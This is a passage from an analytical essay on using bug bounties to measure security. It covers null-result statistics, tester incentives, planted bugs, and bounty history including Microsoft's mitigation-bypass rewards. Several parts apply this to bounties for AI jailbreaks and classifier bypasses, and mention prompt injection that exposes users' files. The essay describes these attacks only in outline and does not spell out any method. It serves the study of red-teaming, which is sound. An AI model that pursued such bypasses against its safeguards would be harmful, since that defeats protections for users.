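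Böhme favoured derivatives and insurance. He thought derivatives gave a more timely signal and insurance was probably costly to arrange, but he presented the comparison as a starting point for discussion. His preference for derivatives assumes that enough informed people trade and that someone neutral decides what counts as a vulnerability. It is also unclear how well a price would reflect the quality of the code. If nobody examines a program, a flaw is unlikely to be discovered before the contract's deadline, so the price would suggest the program is secure whether or not it is. *A Trading Market to Incentivize Secure Software* (2018) revived the idea with contracts on whether somebody will find a vulnerability or fix a bug.

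*Navigating vulnerability markets and bug bounty programs*, a later policy comparison, compares bounty programmes with more testing during development and government purchases of critical flaws. It ranks bounty programmes first for uncovering flaws and getting them disclosed. A programme can do both well and still be a poor measure of the flaws that remain.

### What a null result supports

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes a standard method from mechanical and electrical engineering, in which a test with no failures can certify a system to a stated level of reliability and confidence. The same reasoning applies to a bounty that no one claims.

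Suppose testers find valid bypasses at a constant average rate of r per hour of work. The chance that they find none in T hours is e^(−rT). The higher the rate, the smaller this chance, so finding nothing is evidence against high rates. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce no finds less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−rT) equal to 0.05 gives rT = ln 20, so the 95 per cent upper bound on r is about 3/T.

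If testers spend 3,000 hours without a valid claim, the upper bound on the rate of finds, r, is 3/3,000, or one per 1,000 hours. Attackers who work for A hours succeed at least once with probability 1 − e^(−rA). At the bound, 1,000 hours of work gives them a 1 − e^(−1), or 63 per cent, chance of success. If the test lasts only 1,000 hours, the bound is three finds per 1,000 hours, and the same attackers' chance of success could be as high as 95 per cent.

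| Tester-hours without a valid claim | Upper bound on the rate of finds | Chance of success for attackers who spend 1,000 hours, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 per 100 hours | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 3 per 1,000 hours | 95% |
| 3,000 | 1 per 1,000 hours | 63% |
| 10,000 | 3 per 10,000 hours | 26% |
| 30,000 | 1 per 10,000 hours | about 10% |

These percentages are worst cases, and the real rate may be far lower or even zero. If the rate were one find per 4,300 hours, a 3,000-hour test would have an even chance of finding nothing, so it could not distinguish that rate from zero, yet attackers with 1,000 hours would succeed about a fifth of the time. The 95 per cent is also not the probability that the defence will hold. To estimate that probability, an assessor has to start with a prior opinion about the design and update it. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections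 of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes assessments in which confidence grows as failure-free operation accumulates but shrinks as the assessor predicts further ahead.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula treats every hour as equal, but testers differ greatly in skill. If only 300 of the 3,000 hours came from people capable of finding a bypass, the bound on their rate is one find per 100 hours, and at that rate a team of them would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 hours. How testers divide the hours matters too, because, as Ozment pointed out, a tester has to learn a product before testing it. If that takes 20 hours, 3,000 hours of work provide very little evidence when 300 people spend 10 hours each, but a lot when ten people spend 300 hours each.

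Testers may also repeat one another, as Schneier warned. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao studied the similar assumption that software tests are independent, using a nuclear power plant's safety system as their example. They concluded that it can make assessments "extremely optimistic", because software can be very likely to pass a long test even when its failure rate is undesirably high. Hours that testers spend trying the same few methods could mislead a developer in the same way.

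For most bounties, nobody knows T. Programmes record reports and payments, but people who try and fail usually leave no record. The length of time an offer has been open is a poor substitute, because interest fades. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), as cited by Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024) in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, found that the probability of finding bugs falls in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is a programme's age. The probability after 100 days is therefore 40 per cent of what it was after ten. One reason for the decline is that researchers move on to newer programmes.

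Some successful testers may never make a claim because they dislike the terms, are waiting for a larger reward or have found a better buyer. If only half of all finds lead to claims, the 3,000-hour bound doubles to one find per 500 hours, and the chance that attackers succeed within 1,000 hours rises from 63 to 86 per cent. Attackers can also use methods that bounty rules forbid, and one of them can publish a working method that others can then use without searching for their own.

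The bound also covers only finds that count under the rules, so it would have excluded the flaw that x7mz found in Telegram. It applies only to the version and settings that testers faced. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* discusses the possibility that developers have tuned a system to pass the test. For example, a developer might set a safety classifier's threshold very strictly for a bounty and relax it at launch, when users start complaining about blocked requests. The null result would then not apply to the launched product.

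### When a tester takes part

How much effort a bounty attracts depends partly on what it pays. A tester who works only for money takes part when the reward multiplied by the chance of winning it exceeds the value of the time spent. Forty hours at $50 an hour is worth $2,000, so a $15,000 reward justifies the work only if the chance of winning is better than 13 per cent. At $125 an hour, the rate Schneier used in 1998, the chance must be more than one in three.

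If testers spend 3,000 hours on one $15,000 prize, their average pay is $5 an hour even if somebody is certain to win. If there is an even chance that nobody wins, the expected average falls to $2.50. Anthropic's early test of its jailbreak classifiers was about this size. Most people who work on such terms must either be overestimating their chances or have other reasons to take part, such as curiosity, reputation or the hope of a job. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) models recognition as a partial substitute for cash, so a company can offer smaller bounties when finders gain more standing from their work.

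The same calculation shows how much testing a prize can buy from people who do want the money. If testers stop joining once average pay falls to $50 an hour, $15,000 buys at most 300 hours. Finding nothing in 300 hours cannot rule out a rate of one find per 100 hours. Buying 3,000 hours would take a $150,000 prize, again assuming that somebody is certain to win. If testers thought there was only one chance in ten that anyone could win, it would take $1.5 million. A developer with a strong defence therefore has trouble attracting the testing that would demonstrate its strength, because testers who suspect it is strong stay away.

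Three bug hunters interviewed for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023) said they chose programmes mainly by the rewards for low and medium flaws, because they thought they were unlikely to find anything more serious. Seven said the published table of rewards did not predict what they would earn. Higher pay still has an effect. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) found that Google received more high-value reports after it raised its rewards in July 2024.

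### Bounties as signals

A bounty can reveal something about a developer before anyone tries to claim it. Economists call an action a signal when it shows something about whoever takes it, usually because it would cost others more. Suppose two developers each consider offering $50,000 for every valid bypass. The one with strong safeguards expects 0.1 valid claims on average, so the offer would cost it about $5,000. The one with weak safeguards expects five, which would cost it $250,000. If the offer improves a developer's reputation by an amount worth $100,000, the strong developer gains $95,000 and the weak one loses $150,000. Only the strong developer makes the offer, so customers can infer from the offer alone that its safeguards are strong.

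With these figures, this works only if the reward is between $20,000 and $1 million. At $15,000 a claim, the weak developer expects to pay $75,000 and still profits, because the gain in reputation is worth $100,000. Above $1 million, the strong developer would stay out too.

If only the first winner is paid, customers can no longer tell the two developers apart by the offer. The weak developer then pays at most $50,000 however many bypasses people find, so it gains at least $50,000 by making the offer too. To separate them, a single prize would have to exceed the $100,000 gain in reputation. Many public contests, including Telegram's and Bramah's, have offered one prize to the first winner.

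Customers could instead wait to see whether anyone claims the prize. If claims arrive at random, a weak developer that expects five has less than a 1 per cent chance of receiving none. If its reputation improves only when the prize goes unclaimed, the offer is not worth making, even with a single prize of $50,000. But this test works only if enough people try and customers hear about successful claims, which they may not if testers have signed confidentiality agreements. If so few testers turn up that the weak developer expects half a claim instead of five, it expects to pay only $25,000 at $50,000 a claim, and it can make the same offer as the strong developer and still profit.

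The argument also assumes that developers know whether their defences are strong. A developer that wrongly believes its defence is strong will make the offer in good faith, as Rivest and his colleagues did with RSA-129. A large reward may also be a sign of worry. In the model in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, the best bounty for severe flaws rises with the likelihood that such flaws remain in the product at release, and falls as the company's own testing removes them. A customer who sees a $50,000 bounty can't tell whether the company expects to pay out nothing or is anxious to learn about the worst flaws before criminals do. Publishing the number of claims paid would help, particularly if the company also said how many people had looked for flaws.

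### Planted bugs

Gersbach and colleagues, economists at ETH Zurich, proposed adding an artificial bug to a program and paying people to find it alongside the real ones. Testers would then compete for at least one prize that somebody can certainly win, which addresses the difficulty of attracting people to a strong system. The planted bug has no value to the company in itself, but it raises the expected pay of everyone who searches, and some of them may find real bugs.

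One of their numerical examples has two potential searchers, each with a search cost between 0 and 1. There is an even chance that a real bug exists, and if it does, each person who searches has an even chance of finding it. Finding it is worth 2 to the company, which has a prize budget of 0.5. If the whole budget goes to the real bug, people search only if their cost is below about 0.12, because there may be no bug to find. If the company splits the budget between the real bug and a planted one that everyone who searches will find, the cutoff rises to 0.22. The chance that somebody finds the real bug, if it exists, rises from about 12 to 21 per cent, and the company's expected benefit after paying prizes rises from 0.088 to 0.111.

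In the model, one planted bug gives the full benefit, because the money has the most effect when it all goes to the bug that is easiest to find. Planting helps when real bugs are likely or valuable to find, or when the budget is small. It does not help a company that can already attract as many searchers as it wants.

The company has to prove that it planted the bug, or testers may suspect that it made up the claim afterwards. Gersbach and colleagues suggest a commitment scheme, a cryptographic version of a sealed envelope. Before the search begins, the company publishes a value that is computed from the altered code but reveals nothing about the bug. After the search, it opens the commitment so that anyone can check that the code has not changed. A notary could serve the same purpose. Such proof also distinguishes the proposal from the fraud that worried Ozment, in which the company keeps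 the planting secret and uses it to reset a reward.

Gersbach and colleagues mention that planted bugs could also measure participation, by showing how many researchers are active and how far they have probed the system. They do not work this out, but a rough calculation is simple. Suppose a company plants ten weaknesses and testers find eight of them and nothing else. The testers would have had about a 20 per cent chance of missing a real bypass that was about as hard to find as the planted ones, and about a 4 per cent chance of missing two such bypasses if the chances of finding each were independent. If they had found none of the ten, the absence of real finds would be almost no evidence that the system was secure. This calculation does not require counting hours, because the share of planted weaknesses found reflects both the testers' skill and their effort.

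Ten bugs is still a small sample, since finding eight of them is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. A company also needs different bugs for measuring detection than for attracting testers. The cheapest way to attract testers is to plant one bug that everybody can find, but its discovery shows only that somebody turned up. Measuring how thoroughly they searched takes several bugs of realistic difficulty, which do less to encourage anyone to start.

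Making planted weaknesses realistic is probably the hardest part. Engineers can plant only the kinds of weakness they have thought of, so testers might find all ten planted weaknesses and still miss an important bypass of a kind the engineers hadn't considered. Planting flaws in a live product would also expose its customers, so the company would need a separate test copy. A copy of a safety classifier retrained to include weak spots might no longer behave like the one guarding the real model.

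## Standing bug bounties and what higher pay buys, 1995 to 2025

When Schechter proposed measuring security with rewards in 2002, few software companies paid outsiders for bug reports. By May 2020, HackerOne's customers alone had paid $100 million, half of it in the previous year. Schechter and Ozment had to assume how testers respond to pay, but records from those customers and Google show it.

### From Netscape to HackerOne

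Netscape announced a "Bugs Bounty" on 10 October 1995 for test versions of its Navigator 2.0 browser. Newsbytes' *Netscape Offers Rewards To "Bug Catchers"* (1995) quoted a spokeswoman who believed it was the first contest of its kind. Netscape offered $1,000 for each severe security flaw, with no limit on the number of winners, and goods from its shop for lesser ones. People who found other serious bugs were entered in draws for 50 mugs and 50 polo shirts. Netscape paid only the first person to report a flaw, and only if its staff could reproduce it. The Associated Press' *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks* noted that Netscape also decided what counted as severe. GitHub's bounty rules still work in much the same way.

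In *Bugs Bounty* (1995), an anonymous writer on the Cypherpunks mailing list mocked the prizes, estimating that all 50 mugs cost about as much as one Netscape share. A bigger limitation was that the contest ended when the finished browser shipped, so Netscape offered nothing for flaws in the version most people would use.

The next notable buyer was the security firm iDefense, which in August 2002 began paying up to $400 each for reports of flaws in other companies' products (Delio, 2002, in Wired). According to its *iDEFENSE Labs Website Launch*, the firm dealt with the software's maker, and finders could have public credit or stay anonymous. In a mailing list thread called *IDEFENSE PAYING $$$ FOR VULNS* (2002), Guninski, who later challenged Bernstein over qmail, joked that finders needed a trade union to get more than $400. The programme later paid up to $15,000. In a review of the programme,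 OSVDB (2010), a project that catalogued vulnerabilities, said iDefense had proved there was a significant market and had reminded software companies that nobody was obliged to report flaws to them.

In August 2004 the Mozilla Foundation (2004), the maker of Firefox, began a standing offer of $500 for every critical security flaw found in its own software, with its staff as judges. A Linux company and an internet entrepreneur put up the first money, and six weeks later the foundation reported that more than 400 people had donated over $10,000 more. One of the first winners gave his reward back. According to LinuxSecurity's *More than 1 in 10 Mozilla bug finders turn down cash*, about 80 researchers reported more than 120 flaws in the first six years, and took no payment for 10 to 15 per cent of the serious ones.

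Competition between buyers began in 2005, when TippingPoint, a network security company, launched the Zero Day Initiative to buy flaws, as iDefense already did. eWeek's *Price War* reported that iDefense doubled its prices within days. InformationWeek's *Security Vendors Offer More Cash For Bugs* reported that neither company would say exactly what it paid. Soon afterwards, iDefense publicly offered $10,000 for a new flaw serious enough to make Microsoft issue a critical bulletin. Chickowski's *Is the iDefense challenge worth it?* called the amount unprecedented for a public reward.

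In 2007 a security conference in Vancouver started Pwn2Own, a contest to take over an up-to-date laptop in front of an audience, and the Zero Day Initiative offered $10,000 for the winning flaw. At the same conference two years later, researchers Charlie Miller, Dino Dai Zovi and Alexander Sotirov announced "No More Free Bugs", objecting to unpaid work for large companies when other buyers would pay for it.

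Google began paying bounties in 2010, first for flaws in the code behind its Chrome browser and then for flaws in its websites. Adding websites meant giving permission as well as money, because anyone can test a browser on their own computer, but testing a live website means probing Google's computers. After three years, Google had paid over $2 million for more than 2,000 reports (Chromium Blog, 2013). Also in 2013, SC Media's *Vulnerability rewards programs provide economic incentive* described website bounties as a newer and expanding part of the industry.

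Bugcrowd and HackerOne, both founded in 2012, made bounties practical for companies without Google's staff or fame by supplying testers and handling reports. Most companies start with a private programme, which testers can join only by invitation. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, reported that 79 per cent of HackerOne's programmes were private. The public ones attracted 3.5 times as many testers on average, but about ten times as many invalid reports. Published rules also reassured testers. In a survey of 1,698 of HackerOne's top testers, nearly a quarter said they had withheld a flaw because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared legal trouble.

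### Brokers who resell exploits

The flaws that iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative bought eventually reached the software's maker, who could repair them. Exploit brokers may instead sell flaws to customers who want to use them, and those customers lose what they paid for if the maker finds out. Wang and colleagues, who studied Google's bounties, say brokers tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounty programmes, but for a much narrower range of flaws.

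Matching those prices for every report would be very expensive. A broker can buy only reliable attacks on popular products, while a bounty programme also pays for hundreds of middling flaws. At ten times its early rates, Google would have spent over $20 million on its first 2,000 reports, and brokers might still have outbid it for the few they wanted. A broker can also sell the same exploit to several customers, whereas the software's maker gets only the chance to fix the flaw. Much of the extra money would also go to people who would have reported anyway, such as the Mozilla finders who turned down $500.

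Companies can limit the cost by raising rewards only for the flaws that outside buyers want. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, 2023) studied Chromium and Firefox and recommended paying external bug hunters more for the types of flaw that attackers are likely to exploit. Apple also offers its largest rewards for flaws of this kind.

It is harder to tell how many reports companies lose to other buyers. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, suspected that some testers compare a bounty with what criminals would pay. Criminals can easily make money from a flaw that exposes bank accounts, but stolen social media logins are worth little. Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than similar companies in other sectors, a large gap when the median programme received four. This fits Stamos's theory,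 but Sridhar and Ng acknowledged that better security at financial companies would also explain it.

### Chrome and Firefox, 2013

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounty payments by Google for Chrome and by Mozilla for Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 in 190. Bounty reports accounted for 28 per cent of the repaired flaws listed in Chrome's security advisories and 24 per cent of those in Firefox's.

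According to SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts*, Chrome's bounty programme cost $485 a day and Firefox's cost $658. Each cost about as much as one security engineer, which the researchers estimated at $500 a day. Google paid 371 bounties for flaws in released versions of Chrome, while its most productive employee found 263. The daily costs cover only the rewards, not the work of reading reports, reproducing flaws and rejecting mistaken reports. SecurityWeek also reported that Microsoft still doubted at the time that bounties gave the best return per bug.

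Mozilla paid a flat $3,000 per report, while Google paid $500 or $1,000 for most reports and up to $10,000 for the best. Google received more than two and a half times as many reports for about the same money, perhaps because a small chance of a large reward attracts people cheaply. But Firefox had far more critical flaws, which the researchers attributed to its architecture, so comparing two products cannot separate the effect of the pay from the effect of the code.

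Another rough comparison comes from Mozilla, which received about 20 reports a year when it paid $500 and paid for about 63 a year at $3,000. Reports roughly tripled while pay rose sixfold. By then Firefox was also older and better known, and bug hunting was more common, so pay probably explains only part of the increase.

### The HackerOne estimate, 2021

Economists measure this kind of response with an elasticity, the percentage change in supply divided by the percentage change in price. If a 100 per cent pay rise brings 20 per cent more reports, the elasticity is 0.2. Sridhar and Ng published the first academic estimate for bug hunters. Ng worked at HackerOne, which gave them data that outsiders could not get. They used more than 3,800 monthly records from programmes that began as private, covering over 50,000 valid reports between August 2014 and January 2020.

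Sridhar and Ng estimated how the number of valid reports in a month varied with the programme's average bounty, allowing for its age, the company's industry, revenue and number of Twitter followers, and other factors. Two of the other factors, the company's repair time and the number of companies joining HackerOne, could be effects of the reports as well as causes. A rush of reports slows repairs, and a good year for reports may persuade more companies to join. They therefore predicted repair time from repair times three months earlier, and the number of companies joining from the number of publicised data breaches over the previous nine months, because the current month's reports could not have affected either predictor.

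They estimated that the elasticity of reports with respect to bounty size was between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median programme, so doubling the bounty would bring in about half a report more each month, on top of the usual four. They concluded that testers work largely for experience, reputation or altruism, which they considered good news for small companies that cannot pay much.

They also thought their estimate was probably too low, because they had no measure of how severe each flaw was. Severe flaws earn more and take longer to find. If testers report two severe flaws in one month and six trivial ones in the next, the first month has a higher average bounty and fewer reports, even if the company never changed its prices. They adjusted the other two factors for this kind of feedback, but not the bounty. They had no data on each programme's scope either, and their best model left about 60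 per cent of the variation in reports unexplained.

*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) concludes from the low elasticity that reputation matters more to testers than the bounty, and that companies cannot make up for obstacles to reporting by paying more. That conclusion is too strong, because the elasticity is an average over mostly modest flaws, and the median bounty in the HackerOne data was $367. HackerOne's managers told Sridhar and Ng that newcomers care least about price and the best testers care most, because the best have other opportunities.

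### Google's pay rise, 2024

In July 2024 Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive services, which it calls Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010, and left rewards in the lowest tier unchanged. Its rewards had stayed roughly the same since 2013. This sudden change is better evidence of what higher pay buys than a comparison of different companies, because most other things about the programme stayed the same.

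Wang and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared the bugs that testers reported before and after the change, using 957 distinct bugs from 487 people over 2023 and 2024. They left out bugs from special events and grants, which might have distorted the comparison. The revised version of their paper gives these estimates:

| Kind of bug | Bugs per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity (confidence interval) |
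|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4 to 48.3 | $1,507 to $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 to 15.3 | $2,292 to $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit, meaning exceptional reports | 1.5 to 4.7 | $5,064 to $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

For Tier 0 the estimate was 7.24, with an interval from 2.20 to 32.44. The interval is wide because such bugs were rare, about one every three months before the change and three a month afterwards. Testers clearly responded, but the estimate is too uncertain for anyone to expect a 10 per cent pay rise to bring in 72 per cent more bugs.

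The researchers checked whether the increase simply continued earlier growth by fitting separate trend lines to the months before and after July 2024 and looking for a jump between them. The monthly number of Tier 0 bugs jumped by about 2.3, which was unlikely to be due to chance, but there was no reliable jump in the total. The total is also harder to interpret because Google gave its cloud products their own bounty programme that October. When the researchers excluded cloud bugs, the total no longer rose, but Tier 0 and high-merit bugs still did. They saw no significant change in two other Google programmes whose rewards had stayed the same.

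Long-standing participants contributed most of the extra high-value bugs. The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a small group of them was much more productive than earlier newcomers, and few of that group had come from Google's other programmes. Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of tester. Some come across a bug while using a Google product and report it if the reward makes writing it up worthwhile, and paying them more does not lead them to find more bugs. Professionals choose what to look for and where, so a higher top reward can draw them towards harder targets.

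The data cover only six months after the change. High-value reports seemed to taper off in late 2025, perhaps because testers had already found the easier bugs, so the early response may overstate the effect of a permanent pay rise.

### Why the estimates differ

The studies found similar elasticities for the average bug. Google's 0.21 is very close to the top of the HackerOne range, although the programmes, periods and methods were different. Wang and colleagues found large elasticities only for bugs in the most sensitive services and for exceptional reports. High-severity bugs responded only slightly more to higher pay than the average bug did. Severity describes how bad an attack is, not which service it affects, so the pay rise seems to have changed where testers looked more than how serious the bugs they found were.

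Testers may already have been finding most of the easy bugs they could, whatever the price. Hard bugs take weeks of work that may find nothing, so a professional may ignore them at $30,000 but pursue them at $100,000. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* adds that experts like severe flaws for the technical challenge and because companies judge such reports quickly. These attractions existed before July 2024, so they cannot explain the jump, but they may have made experts more responsive to higher pay.

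Sridhar and Ng cite a finding that the top 7 per cent of HackerOne's testers submitted nearly 40 per cent of valid reports. The average response to higher pay across all testers can be low even when this group responds strongly.

Both studies also measure price by what companies paid, which depends on the bugs testers found. In the two Google programmes whose posted rewards had not changed, the average payment still rose by 76 per cent. Some of the 177 per cent increase in the programme that did raise its rewards may also reflect a different mix of bugs. If so, the price change used to calculate the elasticity is too large, and the resulting estimate is too small.

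### What applies to AI bypasses

Finding a universal jailbreak is more like finding a Tier 0 bug than an average one, since a tester may work for weeks and earn nothing. An AI developer that wants experts to try should therefore probably put extra money into the top reward, and should not count it as a failure if the number of participants barely changes.

How much a null result can show depends heavily on the elasticity assumed. If a bounty attracts 3,000 hours of testing without a valid claim, attackers who spend 1,000 hours could have at most a 63 per cent chance of success. Suppose the developer had doubled the reward, still without a valid claim. If hours respond as average bug reports do, with an elasticity of 0.2, there would have been 3,600 hours of testing and the limit would fall to 57 per cent. With the high-merit figure of 1.34, there would have been about 7,000 hours and the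 limit would fall to 35 per cent.

But neither study measured hours worked. Both counted successful finds, which is reasonable for large software products with a steady supply of flaws. If an AI safeguard is strong, testers could double their effort and still find nothing, so the developer would not know that higher pay had increased effort unless it had recorded how long people worked.

The low elasticity on HackerOne may also depend on the publicity testers get there. Sridhar and Ng report that testers' engagement rises sharply when a company starts publishing the flaws they find. Some AI programmes require confidentiality, because a published jailbreak could help people misuse the model. Testers gain less reputation from work they cannot show, so these programmes probably have to rely more on pay to attract them than programmes on HackerOne do.

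Google was also paying people who already knew its products, some of them for years. A developer opening a bounty for a new classifier has few such people to draw on, and expertise in software flaws may not help much with chemical weapons questions. A large reward could therefore attract a much weaker response at first than Google's did, then a stronger one as people learn how the classifier behaves.

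Competition from other buyers probably varies with the kind of bypass. A prompt injection that gives an attacker someone's email or files is useful for much the same reasons as an ordinary software exploit, so similar buyers might want it. The market for a jailbreak that produces weapons advice is harder to judge, because anyone seeking such advice would have good reason not to advertise a price.

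## Rewards for defeating a defence, 2011 to 2025

Google, Mozilla and HackerOne's customers paid mostly for individual flaws. Microsoft took a broader approach, offering prizes for new defences from 2011 and rewards for techniques that defeated its existing defences from 2013. Google and Apple later offered rewards for defeating particular defences of their own. These programmes are the closest precedent for paying people to bypass an AI safeguard.

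### Why a bypass is worth more than a bug

Windows, Linux and Chrome consist mostly of C and C++ code, and in these languages programmers manage memory by hand. If they forget to check the length of an incoming message, a long one can overwrite neighbouring data. A program may also keep using memory after releasing it for other uses. An attacker who controls the misplaced data can sometimes take over the program. Programmers have made these mistakes for decades, so companies also rely on mitigations.

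Two mitigations recur in Microsoft's rules. Data Execution Prevention (DEP) marks the parts of memory that hold data so that the processor will not run anything there as instructions. Address Space Layout Randomization (ASLR) loads programs at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker cannot rely on anything being at a known address. If there are 256 possible places, a blind guess has a 1 in 256 chance of working, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program.

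Suppose researchers find 200 memory flaws in an operating system in a year, and a mitigation makes 180 of them useless to attackers. If the company buys and repairs one flaw, it removes only that flaw, but if it learns of a way round the mitigation and closes it, it keeps all 180 useless, along with many that nobody has found yet. In Microsoft's *Bounty Evolution* (2013), Katie Moussouris, who led the company's work with outside security researchers, compared the mitigations to a shield and individual bugs to arrows. Her *Congratulations to James Forshaw Recipient of Our First $100,000 Bounty* (2013) added that a stronger shield protects all the software that runs on Windows, including other companies' programs.

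However, a bypass of a defence such as ASLR is useless to an attacker who has no other flaw to combine it with. Microsoft later used this argument when it decided which bypasses to fix.

### The BlueHat Prize

Microsoft announced the BlueHat Prize at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas on 3 August 2011. It offered more than $250,000 in cash and prizes, according to Dark Reading's *New BlueHat Prize contest focused on new ways to defend* (2011). Entrants had to design a new way to stop attackers from exploiting memory flaws in a running program. The first prize was $200,000, and the inventors kept the rights to their ideas. Moussouris (2011) noted in her launch slides that over 90 per cent of private reports of flaws already came straight to Microsoft, which may be why she asked for defences rather than more reports.

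Twenty people or teams entered. The judges, all from Microsoft, gave 40 per cent of the marks for impact, 30 per cent for practicality and 30 per cent for how hard the defence would be to bypass. Moussouris (2012) announced in July that Vasilis Pappas had won the $200,000 first prize and Ivan Fratric the $50,000 second prize. Jared DeMott, in third place, received a software subscription worth $10,000 and an unexpected cheque for the same amount.

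The judges did not expect the winning ideas to last. All three addressed the same attack technique, then common against programs with DEP. According to Microsoft's *Technical Analysis of the Top BlueHat Prize Submissions* (2012), attackers could adapt to the first two with low or moderate effort, and the third would slow programs down too much for wide use. Microsoft still put features from Fratric's entry, and from related earlier research, into a preview of EMET, a free tool that added protections to Windows programs. A defence that stops current attacks for a year or two can be worth having, but the judges could only estimate how long a defence would work.

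### The Mitigation Bypass Bounty

In June 2013 Microsoft began paying cash directly for flaws and attack techniques, through three offers that Moussouris announced in Microsoft's *Heart of Blue Gold* (2013). The Mitigation Bypass Bounty paid up to $100,000 for a new technique that defeated the protections in the latest version of Windows. The BlueHat Bonus for Defense paid winners of that bounty up to $50,000 more for describing a way to block the technique. The third offer ran for 30 days and paid up to $11,000 for critical flaws in a test version of Internet Explorer. Brokers seldom bought flaws in unfinished software, so some researchers had been keeping them until the finished version was released.

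The bypass bounty had no closing date. Microsoft had been learning about new techniques from annual contests such as Pwn2Own and from attacks on its customers, and Moussouris wrote that the company did not want to wait for the next contest.

Microsoft's *New Bounty Program Details* (2013) required testers to submit a detailed paper and a working exploit that used their technique against a real vulnerability. The technique had to work reliably, apply to a whole class of memory flaws and affect a high-risk kind of program, such as a browser. According to Microsoft's *Mitigation Bypass and Bounty for Defense Terms*, it also had to be unknown to Microsoft and previously unpublished. The vulnerability could be one that Microsoft had already repaired, so testers did not have to find a new flaw before starting on the defence.

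James Forshaw, a researcher at Context Information Security, won Microsoft's first $100,000 bounty in October 2013. Thomas Garnier, a Microsoft engineer, had already found a variant of the same kind of attack, but Microsoft paid Forshaw in full because of the quality of his report and the further variants it described. He might have received less under a stricter reading of the novelty rule. Similarly, the finder of the Pixel lock-screen bypass nearly lost his reward because his report was a duplicate. In November 2013 Microsoft opened the bounty to people who had found new techniques in real attacks, provided they registered and signed an agreement first. Moussouris expected this to widen the pool from a handful of inventors to potentially thousands of people.

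In February 2014, Microsoft paid its second $100,000 bounty to Yang Yu, a researcher at the Chinese security company NSFOCUS. He had presented a bypass of DEP and ASLR at a conference the year before. Microsoft patched it within five months, and Threatpost reported that this was the first time Microsoft had treated a mitigation bypass as a vulnerability.

Microsoft did not always fix the bypasses it paid for. In July 2014 it added new protections to Internet Explorer without announcing them. Three researchers at HP's Zero Day Initiative noticed that exploits had stopped working, and by October, according to Threatpost, they had attacks that defeated two of the protections. Microsoft paid them $125,000, of which $100,000 was for the bypass, SecurityWeek reported. It then declined to patch the bypass, saying it did not affect the browser's default configuration. HP disagreed and published code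 demonstrating the problem on Windows 7 and 8.1, according to Help Net Security's *HP releases exploit code for IE zero-day that Microsoft won't patch*. The bounty rules did not specify what Microsoft owed its customers after buying a bypass.

Microsoft doubled the defence bonus to $100,000 in August 2015. According to Microsoft (2015), a good defence should eliminate a common class of flaw or break an important attack technique. A proposal should include a careful analysis of how attackers would adapt. The defence should have almost no effect on speed and must never block legitimate software by mistake. A safety classifier could not meet that last requirement because it always blocks some innocent requests.

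### Known bypasses and exclusions

Microsoft had paid more than $1 million by June 2018 and had fixed many of the bypasses it received. It had also struggled to tell researchers what would count and how much they would earn, so it divided the rewards into tiers. The maximum depended on the kind of bypass and the quality of the report:

| Kind of bypass | High-quality report | Low-quality report |
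|---|---|---|
| Fundamental new technique that defeats current mitigations universally | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Fault in the design of a mitigation | $45,000 | $20,000 |
| Fault in how Microsoft built a mitigation | $15,000 | $5,000 |

A design fault is worth more because fixing a few lines of code will not remove it, and other attackers can probably reach it by different routes.

Control Flow Guard, which checks that a program jumps only to places its programmers intended, attracted so much research that Microsoft removed it from the bounty in June 2018. Microsoft had already excluded four kinds of known bypass between October 2017 and March 2018. Microsoft (2018) explained that it now understood the design's limitations and would learn little from further bypasses until it had addressed them. It kept the feature in Windows as a useful extra layer, and hoped to bring it back into the bounty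 after improving it. In August 2018 Microsoft accidentally put Control Flow Guard back in the published scope, and did not correct the mistake until October.

Microsoft stopped paying for bypasses of Control Flow Guard because it knew of too many. That was a reasonable way to manage a research budget, but anyone who later looked only at the list of payments would have found no new bypasses.

Microsoft also reported that the number of vulnerabilities attackers were known to have exploited had fallen steadily over eight years, and gave its mitigations part of the credit. The figure counts only detected attacks, and Microsoft could not separate the effect of the bounty from that of its own engineers' work. The bounty's clearer benefit was that Microsoft could learn about new techniques earlier. Before 2013 it had relied more on studying attacks already under way, so each new protection came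 after the technique it was meant to stop.

### Google's Linux kernel targets

Google Kubernetes Engine runs customers' programs in containers, which are separate compartments on a shared computer. These containers share a kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw can let an attacker escape. In 2020 Google set up kCTF, a test system that outsiders could attack. Testers started inside a container and won by breaking out and reading a flag, a secret text stored outside it. Vela (2022) reported in *Making Linux Kernel Exploit Cooking Harder* that every winner so far had exploited a flaw in the Linux kernel, although Google accepted attacks on any part of the service.

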